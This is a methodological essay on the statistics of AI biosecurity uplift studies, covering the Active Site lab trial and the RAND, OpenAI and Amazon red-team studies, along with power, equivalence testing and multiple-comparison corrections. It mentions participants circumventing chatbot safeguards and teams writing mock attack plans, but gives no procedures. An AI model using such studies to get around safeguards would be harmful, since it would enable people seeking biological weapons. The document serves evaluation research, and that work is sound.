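The per-protocol result deserves less weight than the main one, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the arms less comparable. For example, if using a chatbot kept struggling participants from quitting, while similar people in the control arm quit, the chatbot arm would contain more weak participants. The two arms lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12, which is reassuring but does not show that they lost the same kinds of people. The researchers also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

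Chatbots may also have made cell culture faster. On average, people in the chatbot arm spent about six fewer days without a success. This average includes people who never succeeded, so it partly reflects the chatbot arm's higher success rate. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with chatbots and four without.

The researchers then looked at how far people got in the tasks they did not finish. They had registered one intermediate milestone for each task. The chatbot arm reached three of the four milestones more often, though none of the differences was significant, and the rates for virus production were almost identical. The researchers later divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

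Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than getting 21 heads from 22 coin tosses, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few extra people who get far can put one arm ahead at every step. Hong and colleagues therefore recorded each person's furthest step in a task and estimated whether people with chatbots tended to get further. The probability that chatbots helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. Given their weak priors, these probabilities correspond very roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04. The evidence consistently favours some benefit, but it is not strong for every task.

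Some of the steps were also easier to pass than they sound. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio later analyzed chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the chatbot arm as requesting the correct materials for cloning, but many of them had requested several options that happened to include the correct ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the correct materials in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. Passing this step was therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the original count suggested.

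### Borrowing information across tasks

The primary endpoint produced nine successes, but the five individual tasks produced 279. To use that information, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of chatbots on that task

The skill term accounts for the fact that one person's five results are related, so the model does not treat the 765 results as if they came from 765 different people. The last term, which the word "hierarchical" refers to, applies only to people in the chatbot arm. It allows chatbots to have a different effect on each task, but assumes that these effects vary around a common average, which the model estimates from the data.

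The estimates for the individual tasks then influence one another, which statisticians call partial pooling or borrowing information. Cloning had only 26 successes, so its own data are a weak guide to the effect of chatbots, and the model pulls the cloning estimate towards the average for all the tasks. Cell culture had 95 successes, so its estimate depends more on its own data.

For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. If the model and its prior assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside it. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The registered analysis had the same upper limit, but its interval describes a different quantity.

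Pooling made the estimate for the core tasks much more precise. The upper end of the pooled interval is 3.4 times the lower end, compared with 11 times for the registered interval. Pooling also reversed the direction of the result, from an observed ratio of 0.79 to an estimated 1.32, because of the assumption that chatbots have related effects on all five tasks.

This assumption may not hold. Pipetting and cell culture supplied 217 of the 279 successes, while cloning and virus production were the main obstacles to completing the sequence. The trial's transcripts suggest that chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. A chatbot could therefore help with cell culture but have no effect on cloning, or even make it harder. Also, only people who passed cell culture could attempt virus production, so help with the first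 could look like help with the second.

The researchers chose among four versions of the model by testing how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The version with pooling scored −309.0, and the next best, which estimated each task separately, scored −310.8 (higher is better). The difference is small, so there was little reason to prefer one over the other. All four versions gave broadly similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks.

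The pooled analysis was also post-hoc: the researchers designed it after seeing the results. They openly say they did this because the planned analyses had too little power. Even so, researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have many options, including which tasks to combine and which model to use, and they may settle on one that makes chance patterns look meaningful. The registered endpoint gives a much less precise estimate, but its 5% false-positive limit still holds. The pooled estimate is a good reason to test for a modest uplift in a new trial, but weaker evidence that the uplift exists.

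Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, does not separate the two analyses. It gives the 5% and 7% completion rates and then a best estimate that uplift "lies between 0.69x and 2.4x". That range comes from the post-hoc model. The registered analysis gave a much wider range, 0.24 to 2.62, which the summary does not report.

### Did the trial lower the risk?

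Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, thinks the result should reassure people somewhat. In a 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, he calls the trial "very informative" because it surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. He adds that it gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do without chatbots, a question on which experts had disagreed.

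Parry and colleagues measured this change of opinion. Before and after the result, they asked forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

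The result does give good evidence against some of the larger effects people expected. If the success rate with chatbots had been 27%, as the median forecaster predicted, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been extremely unlikely. The 95% interval for the chatbot arm's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. The interval for the difference between the arms runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with chatbots to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 15-point gain forecasters expected and the 22-point gain in the plan.

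The risk ratio leads to a different conclusion. The forecasters' median success rates, 12% without chatbots and 27% with them, imply a ratio of 2.25, and the plan implied 2.15. Both lie inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore inconsistent with the forecasters' absolute numbers but compatible with their view of how much chatbots help in relative terms. Much of the surprise was how hard the tasks were, with or without a chatbot.

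The absolute rate is the right measure of the chance that a particular novice could do this work in eight weeks with a mid-2025 chatbot, and it was low. But the trial's absolute rates depend on its time limit and on a laboratory that someone else had stocked, so the baseline would be different for a real attacker with more time or fewer resources. The ratio is more useful for estimating how much chatbots increase existing risk, and a doubling remains possible.

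Hong and colleagues mostly acknowledge this, calling the trial underpowered and saying that the low number of successes limits what it can show. They are more confident in the abstract, where they conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Whether the data support that conclusion depends on whether a doubling counts as substantial. Press coverage can lose the distinction altogether. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the models "provided no significant uplift", though it also gave the number of people who completed the core tasks.

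The trial also left unclear whether heavier chatbot use helped. Some participants barely used the chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot arm never uploaded an image, so more skilled users might have benefited more. The researchers report that heavier users did no better at cell culture and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the odds ratio for each standard deviation of extra use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so this null result is compatible with a large effect. The comparison was also not randomized, because participants chose how much to use the chatbots.

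Other evidence makes a very large laboratory effect look unlikely but leaves a moderate one plausible. In the computer-based experiment by Zhang and colleagues, access to models more than tripled novices' accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. A threefold gain falls outside the Active Site interval, so the laboratory trial gives some reason to think the full benefit did not carry over to physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, interprets the two studies this way and argues that AI is removing the intellectual barriers faster than the physical ones. It adds that an attacker might avoid the physical barriers by having trained staff or an automated laboratory carry out a plan designed with AI.

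### Newer models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. The closest thing is a transcript analysis of the same 153 people by Rodriguez and colleagues. They found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts less well. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but better advice may not lead people to complete more tasks, so only another trial with a control arm can test it.

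Their analysis also bears on why the chatbots did not help more. Bad advice may have stopped many participants before their manual skills were tested. If so, the null result may be weaker evidence than some people thought that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice rather than reading. If 29 participants used suitable materials and a suitable method for cloning, and 12 succeeded, then up to 41% of those with a workable plan managed the hands-on part. However, the 29 were not a random sample and may have been the more able participants.

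A repeat of the same size could easily produce another null result. After learning the 2025 outcome, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the chatbot arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the control arm's rate stayed at 6.6%, detecting an 11% rate in the chatbot arm with 90% power would take about 700 people per arm. The forecasters could be too cautious, though, and a jump to 25% would be easy to detect with the original sample.

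The baseline that Righetti values is also still too imprecise for planning a trial. Five of the 76 people in the control group succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%. Detecting a doubling would require about 820 people per arm if the true rate were 3%, but only about 140 if it were 14%.

Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and proposes running such trials every six months. He says most of the costs are fixed, so doubling the sample should cost less than twice as much. Making trials fast enough is harder than making them larger, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

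## How to tell "no effect found" from "effect shown to be small"

The confidence interval is the first thing to look for in a study with a null result, because it shows whether the data exclude an uplift large enough to matter.

In the invented study of 40 novices, 35% of the treatment arm and 20% of the control arm succeeded, a difference of 15 percentage points with a standard error of 13.9 points. The approximate 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, runs from −12 to +42 points. If 20% of people succeed without the chatbot, the data are compatible with a chatbot that cuts the success rate to 8% and with one that triples it to 60%. For the invented study with 5,000 people per arm, the interval runs only from −1 to +2 points.

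Even a tie leaves a lot of uncertainty in a small study. If four of 20 people had succeeded in each arm, the observed difference would be zero and the p-value would be 1. The confidence interval would still extend about 25 percentage points either way, so it would not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

This simple formula fails when almost nobody succeeds. If nobody in either arm succeeds, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that 40 failures were enough to rule out any effect of the chatbot. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval from about −16 to +16 percentage points.

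For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval usually matters most. If it is still large, the study has not shown that the uplift is small. The upper end is not a forecast, though, because effects near the ends of an interval fit the data less well than effects near the middle.

### The RAND red-team study

The RAND Corporation's study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is a well-known null result. In it, 45 researchers played attackers, working in 15 teams of three, called cells. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan for one of four fictional scenarios.

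Twelve of these teams, the "red cells", formed the main comparison. In each scenario, one red cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. The report does not name the models, which date from summer 2023. Most cells were meant to include a strategist, someone with experience of biology and someone with experience of language models, so the study did not test novices.

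Four experts in biology and four in security rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. The main outcome, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a plan that scored high on one and very low on the other got a low viability score.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
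| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the four without one (p = 0.64). Later accounts often mention this p-value alongside the total of 15 teams, but it comes from the 12 red cells, which gave one observation each.

The published scores are enough to calculate an interval. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, reproduces the p-value of 0.64 and gives a 95% interval from −1.25 to +0.80 points. Comparing cells only with others in the same scenario gives a similar range, from −1.4 to +1.0.

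This interval is more informative than "no significant difference". On RAND's scale, a 3 means a plan has significant flaws, a 4 means it has multiple flaws and needs more work, and "satisfactory" starts at 7. Adding the upper end of the interval, 0.80, to the internet-only average gives 4.3, which is still well short of satisfactory. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large average improvement from these two chatbots.

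The evidence is weaker for each chatbot separately. For LLM A alone, the interval runs from −1.8 to +2.0. The LLM A cells scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only cells on operational feasibility, with a p-value of 0.14 and an interval from about −0.5 to +2.3. This difference comes from one of several secondary comparisons and could easily be due to chance, but the data don't exclude a sizeable benefit.

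The intervals are wide partly because the cells differed so much. In the third scenario, RAND added two cells with little knowledge of biology or language models and one whose members were expert at getting round chatbots' safeguards. The first two scored 2.12 and 1.25. The last scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, although only four experts judged its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by its chat logs, that cell seems to have succeeded mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was in a cell appeared to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

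The safeguards also limit what the result can show. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet, which made the two conditions more alike. The study did not test models without safeguards.

### How the wording changed

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample may explain the lack of significance, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But their first key finding is that planning a biological attack currently lies beyond chatbots' "capability frontier as assistive tools". The chat logs and low scores give this some support. However, teams scored low with and without chatbots, which shows that the task was hard for them but not how much a chatbot added.

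Summaries of the report used stronger wording. In its own description of the report, RAND says that language models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, a claim that depends heavily on what 12 cells could measure. DailyAI, a news site, covered the result under the heading "We're OK for now".

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. He thinks this may be an overstatement because the study examined only planning. He also correctly points out that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants. But the chatbot cells had the lower average, so a significant result would have suggested that chatbots made the plans worse. The stronger reason for caution is that the interval for the difference includes some improvement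 with chatbots.

Later researchers have not always described the RAND study accurately. Gupta and colleagues correctly report that it found no significant difference and tested models from summer 2023. They later call it a test of GPT-4, although RAND withheld the models' names.

Mouton and colleagues' 2024 result is not evidence about current models. They tested 2023 models, and said they could not tell how far those models were from being useful or how long their finding would last. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. They argue from examples and did not repeat the experiment.

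### Power calculations after the study

RAND's report also says that its sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point in viability. The published scores suggest that it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a change that size. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 points. The report adds that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. About 20 times is a better estimate, because 0.22 is about 4.5 times smaller than 1.0 and the required sample grows with the square of that ratio.

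These are calculations for effect sizes that someone has chosen. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show why observed power, which instead uses the effect that the study happened to find, adds nothing to the p-value. For a large study with a two-sided 5% test, observed power is very nearly

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − z)

where z is the size of the observed effect divided by its standard error, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The p-value also depends only on z, so anyone who knows one of the two can work out the other. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50%, 0.10 to 38%, 0.30 to 18% and 0.64 to about 7%.

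Observed power can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two studies have p-values of 0.10 and 0.30. The first is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. But it also has higher observed power, so someone might reason that it had a better chance of finding an effect, failed to, and is therefore better evidence that no effect exists. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the "power approach paradox". They found articles recommending this general kind of power calculation in 19 journals, at least two of which had a policy of asking for it.

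A power calculation done after the data are in can be legitimate, depending on where the effect size comes from. *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) plans a blood-pressure experiment around a fall of 15 mm Hg because that is the fall the experiment needs to detect. The power for that fall describes the design, whatever the result. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) likewise notes that earlier authors warned against extending the criticism of observed power to every calculation done after data collection.

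Hoenig and Heisey go further and argue that no power calculation helps to interpret the data once a confidence interval is available. In their example, the estimated effect is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, which is just short of significance, and the interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. If the true effect were 4, the study would have had about a 97% chance of a significant result. But 4 is inside the interval, so the nonsignificant result does not show that the effect is smaller than 4, even with such high power.

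RAND's data are stronger evidence against a one-point improvement than the power calculation alone would suggest. The study had only about a 50% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. But the chatbot cells did slightly worse than the others, and the interval for the two chatbots combined ends at +0.80, below one point.

A 2024 blog post, *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, defends the smallest detectable effect as a decent rough guide to a study's uncertainty, but agrees that the interval is a better one. This seems right. Power is useful to someone planning a study, or to a reader who knows only the sample size and that the result was not significant. A reader who has the counts or scores is better off calculating the interval.

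### Testing whether an effect is small

To test directly whether an effect is small, researchers reverse the null hypothesis.

To show that an effect is small, researchers first choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter for the decision. If the margin is 20 percentage points, the null hypothesis is that the chatbot raises the success rate by at least 20 points. The researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the uplift. If its upper end is below 20 points, they reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level and conclude that the uplift is smaller than the margin. They use a 90% interval because it leaves 5% beyond each end, and only the upper end matters here. If the true uplift were exactly 20 points, researchers would wrongly conclude that it was smaller in about 5% of studies.

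This is a non-inferiority test. The name comes from drug trials, where researchers want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. In an uplift study, the bad outcome is that participants do better, so researchers have to show that the chatbot is not much better than a search engine. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls a test against an upper limit a test for inferiority, so checking which effect the researchers excluded is safer than relying on the name.

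An equivalence test has a margin on each side of zero. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the margin in one direction or the other. In 1987, Donald Schuirmann showed that researchers can reject this hypothesis at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests and requiring both to succeed. Uplift studies usually need only the upper test, because they aren't designed to detect whether a chatbot hinders attackers.

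The hypothetical study of 40 people fails the non-inferiority test because its 90% interval runs from −8 to +38 points, far past a margin of 20. The tie, with four successes in each group, would also fail because its interval extends almost 21 points in each direction.

For RAND's red cells, the 90% interval runs from −1.06 to +0.61. With a margin of one point, the result passes a non-inferiority test but narrowly fails an equivalence test, because the lower end is just below −1. With a margin of half a point, it fails both. Mouton and colleagues did not plan these tests, so the tests only illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

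Researchers can run an ordinary significance test alongside an equivalence test, and Lakens describes the four possible combinations of results. An effect can be both statistically significant and small. If 1,100 of 5,000 people succeeded with a chatbot and 1,000 of 5,000 without it, the two-point gain would be significant, and the data would rule out a five-point gain. The invented study of 40 people is "undetermined" because its data rule out neither zero nor a large effect. Many small uplift studies are also undetermined, and "no significant difference" describes them poorly.

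### How many people it takes

Studies need more people to exclude smaller effects. The table assumes a 20% control success rate, a one-sided 5% level for each test and 80% power, and it uses the normal approximation.

| Margin | People per arm: non-inferiority, no true effect | People per arm: equivalence, no true effect | People per arm: non-inferiority, true uplift of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
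| 20 points | 50 | 69 | 96 |
| 10 points | 198 | 275 | 860 |
| 5 points | 792 | 1,097 | impossible |

The first column comes from

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.84)² / margin²

where p is the success rate in both arms. As with detecting an effect, halving the margin quadruples the sample. Requiring the upper end of a 95% interval to be below the margin, which is stricter, raises 50 to 63 and 198 to 252.

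The last column shows what happens if the chatbot helps a little. To exclude a 10-point uplift when the true uplift is five points, the study has to distinguish effects only five points apart. If the true uplift equals the margin, the study should pass only 5% of the time, however large the sample. A planner who assumes no effect may therefore recruit far too few people to show that a modest uplift is within the margin.

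Lakens calculates that, for outcomes measured as scores, an equivalence test needs about 70 people per arm to rule out effects of half a standard deviation in either direction, and 1,713 per arm to rule out effects of a tenth of a standard deviation. With 28 people per arm, the test can rule out only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most studies of hands-on laboratory uplift to be too small for "any real statistical power". If they are right, most such studies won't be able to rule out a moderate uplift, even when there is none.

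A badly run study can also pass one of these tests for the wrong reason. Mistakes that make the two arms more alike hinder researchers who are looking for an effect but help those trying to show that an effect is small. Unhelpful safeguards, poor training or a control arm that secretly uses chatbots can bring the observed uplift closer to zero. Lakens calls this asymmetry inherent and says that sceptics can settle the matter only by repeating the study independently.

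### Who should choose the margin?

Researchers can set the margin at the smallest effect their sample is large enough to rule out. Lakens suggests this for psychology when there is no theoretical or practical basis for deciding which effects matter. The margin would be about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people per group and about 0.9 with 20.

Basing the margin on how many people a study recruits makes sense for a researcher deciding whether an effect is worth studying, but it is a bad rule for safety. A developer who recruited fewer people would get a wider margin and could then declare a larger uplift acceptable. Lakens says that a margin chosen this way cannot show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone else. He contrasts it with drug development, where regulators often set the limits, for example by treating differences of up to 20% as clinically unimportant.

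For uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests with "prespecified, policy-relevant bounds". This means basing the margin on a judgement about harm, and the sample size on the margin. They also propose that national AI safety institutes review studies independently before data collection starts. The institutes could check the margin then, so that a developer with a commercial interest in a reassuring result would not choose it alone.

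Whoever chooses the margin has to decide whether to express it as a difference or a ratio. The Active Site trial would rule out an effect as large as the margin if the margin were 10 percentage points, but not if it were a doubling. A ratio suits a concern about how much chatbots add to an existing danger, but it is hard to estimate when few control participants succeed, as in that trial.

A margin that suits one stage of a task may also be too wide for the whole task. Suppose an attack has three stages that all have to succeed, and a chatbot multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.25. The overall chance almost doubles, since 1.25³ is 1.95. Three separate studies, one per stage, could each rule out an increase of more than 50% even though the overall chance of success nearly doubles.

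Setting a threshold in advance does not help much if researchers test only whether the uplift exceeds it. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as an increase that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed it only for radiological weapons. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the uplift may have been small, or the study may have been too imprecise to confirm material uplift. An interval whose upper end was below the threshold would be evidence that the uplift was small. More generally, Hoenig and Heisey note that the choice of null hypothesis decides where the burden of proof lies.

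Any margin is arbitrary, since nothing changes suddenly between an uplift of nine points and one of 11. The 5% significance level is arbitrary in the same way. But anyone who treats "no significant difference" as reassurance without choosing a margin has still accepted whatever uplift the study was too small to detect, and the smaller the study, the larger that uplift is. If the researchers publish the interval, people who disagree about the margin can apply their own.

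The objection is stronger when researchers choose the margin after seeing the results. Someone who knew that RAND's 90% interval ended at +0.61 could pick a margin of 0.7 and report equivalence. For this reason, reporting guidelines for randomised trials call for researchers to fix the margin in advance. Lakens adds that an abstract claiming equivalence should state the margin.

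## How corrections and strict thresholds produce more null results

Most uplift studies measure several outcomes, and every extra significance test raises the probability of a false positive. Researchers usually guard against this by making each test stricter. Unless they also recruit more people, the stricter tests miss more real effects.

### What a correction costs

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anything, and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly returning a null result, so all 20 would do so in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of such studies. The other 64% would report at least one significant difference that isn't real.

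The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall level of 5%, a result is significant only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test (20 × 0.25%).

The table shows how much corrections and stricter thresholds reduce power in a study with 63 people per arm, which has 80% power to detect a standardised difference of 0.5 with a single two-sided test. The power figures are for any one outcome.

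| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction | Corrected threshold | Power with 63 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 80% | 63 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 59% | 94 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 50% | 107 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 41% | 120 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 31% | 137 |

The required sample size grows fastest with the first few extra tests. Going from one test to five adds 31 people per arm, while going from five to 50 adds only 43 more.

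The second column is correct only if the outcomes are unrelated, which is rarely true in an uplift study. A participant who writes an accurate plan will usually write a fairly complete one too. When outcomes are related, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the table shows, but the Bonferroni threshold stays the same. If 20 outcomes always gave the same result, they would amount to a single test, and the correction would needlessly cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.25%.

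### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The best-known dispute over a correction in this field concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

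Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm it came from. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

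With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness. The students' gains were 0.25 and 0.41. Innovation scores were low with and without GPT-4, and OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time.

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each metric, task and cohort. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons, so a correction covering all of them would set the threshold at 0.001. No difference was significant after the correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

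That footnote is enough for a rough calculation of the uncertainty. It does not specify a cohort, but if it refers to the experts, a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less means that the gain of 0.88 was at least 1.68 standard errors above zero. The standard error was therefore at most 0.52 points, and the 95% interval could be as wide as −0.2 to +1.9. "Mild" may fairly describe the estimate, but "at most" is a claim about the upper end of the interval, which could be about twice as high as the estimate.

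By the same reasoning, the experts' observed gain was at least 0.47 standard deviations. That is larger than the 0.1 to 0.3 that Naqvi and colleagues report as typical when education researchers compare two active forms of teaching.

### Did the correction hide an effect?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI should not have applied a Bonferroni correction. He thinks the correction suits "fishing expeditions", in which researchers test many relationships without a hypothesis and report whichever looks striking. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. OpenAI reported in a footnote that this test would have been significant without the correction. Marcus calls the result the opposite of p-hacking,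 the practice of trying analyses until one reaches significance, though he guesses that OpenAI did it by accident.

Walsh describes the same objection more broadly, writing that the results would have been significant without the correction. In the footnote, that claim applies only to total accuracy.

OpenAI says little to justify the correction, but without it, 50 tests would produce two or three false positives on average even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI wanted to know about each stage separately, and a significant result at one stage is weak evidence if any of nine other accuracy tests could also have produced one by chance. OpenAI also questions its own method, noting that these statistical tools were built to limit false positives, while false negatives may do far more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

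Whether a correction is appropriate depends on the claim. Tests belong in one family if a significant result in any of them would lead researchers to the same conclusion. The conclusion "GPT-4 helps with at least one stage" could come from any of ten accuracy tests, five for each cohort, so it needs a correction for ten. The conclusion "GPT-4 makes experts more accurate overall" rests on one test of their total scores, so it needs no correction. Self-rated difficulty has little to do with either conclusion, and including it in the correction only makes the accuracy tests stricter.

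Marcus is right that correcting for 50 tests was a poor way to answer the main question, but his preferred test was not the only obvious one. OpenAI listed five metrics without naming a primary one, and completeness is about as relevant to danger as accuracy. Testing both metrics in both cohorts would mean four tests and a corrected threshold of 0.0125, and it is unclear from the footnote whether total accuracy would pass. The result is real evidence of uplift, but weaker than it would be if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary endpoint beforehand.

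Some of Marcus's other evidence is less convincing. Experts with GPT-4 were more accurate on all five tasks, which he compares to getting five tails from five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the more able ones happened to be in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on all five. If each person's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the GPT-4 arm would lead on every task about one time in six by chance alone.

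In OpenAI's study, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. OpenAI used that threshold because scores near the top seemed the most worrying. The fourfold difference is based on only five successes, and Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. The task was also picked out of ten comparisons, and statistical corrections exist to account for that kind of selection.

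Marcus proposes a better way to settle the matter than these arguments. He wants a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, which would need no correction.

### Two cohorts of 50 are not a study of 100

OpenAI's decision to analyse experts and students separately also reduced its power. Suppose GPT-4 improves performance by 0.5 standard deviations in both cohorts. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the power would be as follows:

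| Analysis | Power |
|---|---|
| One test of all 100 participants | 80% |
| One test of a single cohort, uncorrected | 54% |
| One test of a single cohort, corrected for 2 tests | 41% |
| One test of a single cohort, corrected for 50 tests | 8% |

Testing both cohorts with a correction for two tests gives about a 65% chance that at least one result is significant, which is still lower than the combined test's chance. With a correction for 50 tests, the minimum detectable effect for a single cohort is about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the combined test. This fits OpenAI's remark that the study could detect only very large effects.

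Keeping the cohorts apart made sense because they had different training and used different versions of GPT-4. A combined estimate would average the effect of an unrestricted model with that of a restricted one. Combining the cohorts also reduces power if only one group benefits. If GPT-4 helps experts by 0.5 standard deviations and students not at all, the combined test has about 34% power, compared with 54% for the experts alone.

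Comparing the cohorts' separate results also adds uncertainty. The difference between the experts' gain of 0.88 and the students' gain of 0.25 has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. Marcus compares the cohorts and concludes that experts are the greater worry, because GPT-4 seemed to help them at every stage while few of the non-experts reached a high score. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison, partly because its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected.

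The scoring may also have reduced power. Anyone who missed an early step in part of a task got no credit for later steps in that part. Walsh observes that a person who made one early mistake could therefore score much like someone who knew nothing. Large penalties for single mistakes make scores vary more between people of similar ability, which makes an effect harder to detect.

Recruiting more people would have increased statistical power, but OpenAI kept the sample small partly for safety reasons, since each participant learns something about creating biological threats. That limit makes it more important to get as much power as possible from the participants.

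### Amazon's requirement of two significant results

Gupta and colleagues set a stricter rule in advance for Amazon's study of 527 people. For each of the four kinds of weapon, they divided participants into three groups, most with about 45 people. The first group wrote an attack plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. The second wrote a plan without the model and then stopped, and the third had the model from the start.

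This design gives two measures of uplift. "Generative" uplift compares plans written with the model against all first-day plans written without it. "Revisionist" uplift compares the revised plans with the same people's first drafts.

Experts scored the plans on many metrics. A domain counted as showing material uplift only if at least one metric improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to meet the 10% minimum and be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. Only the radiological domain met these criteria. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans by close to the threshold amount, but it did not improve the technical side.

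Gupta and colleagues do not state how many tests they corrected for, but their scoring scheme allows a rough estimate. Experts rated each stage of a plan on five metrics and the whole plan on up to four more. A biological plan had five rated stages, so it would have 29 metrics if the experts used every metric at every stage. Counted the same way, the four domains would have 104 metrics in total, or 208 tests across both comparisons.

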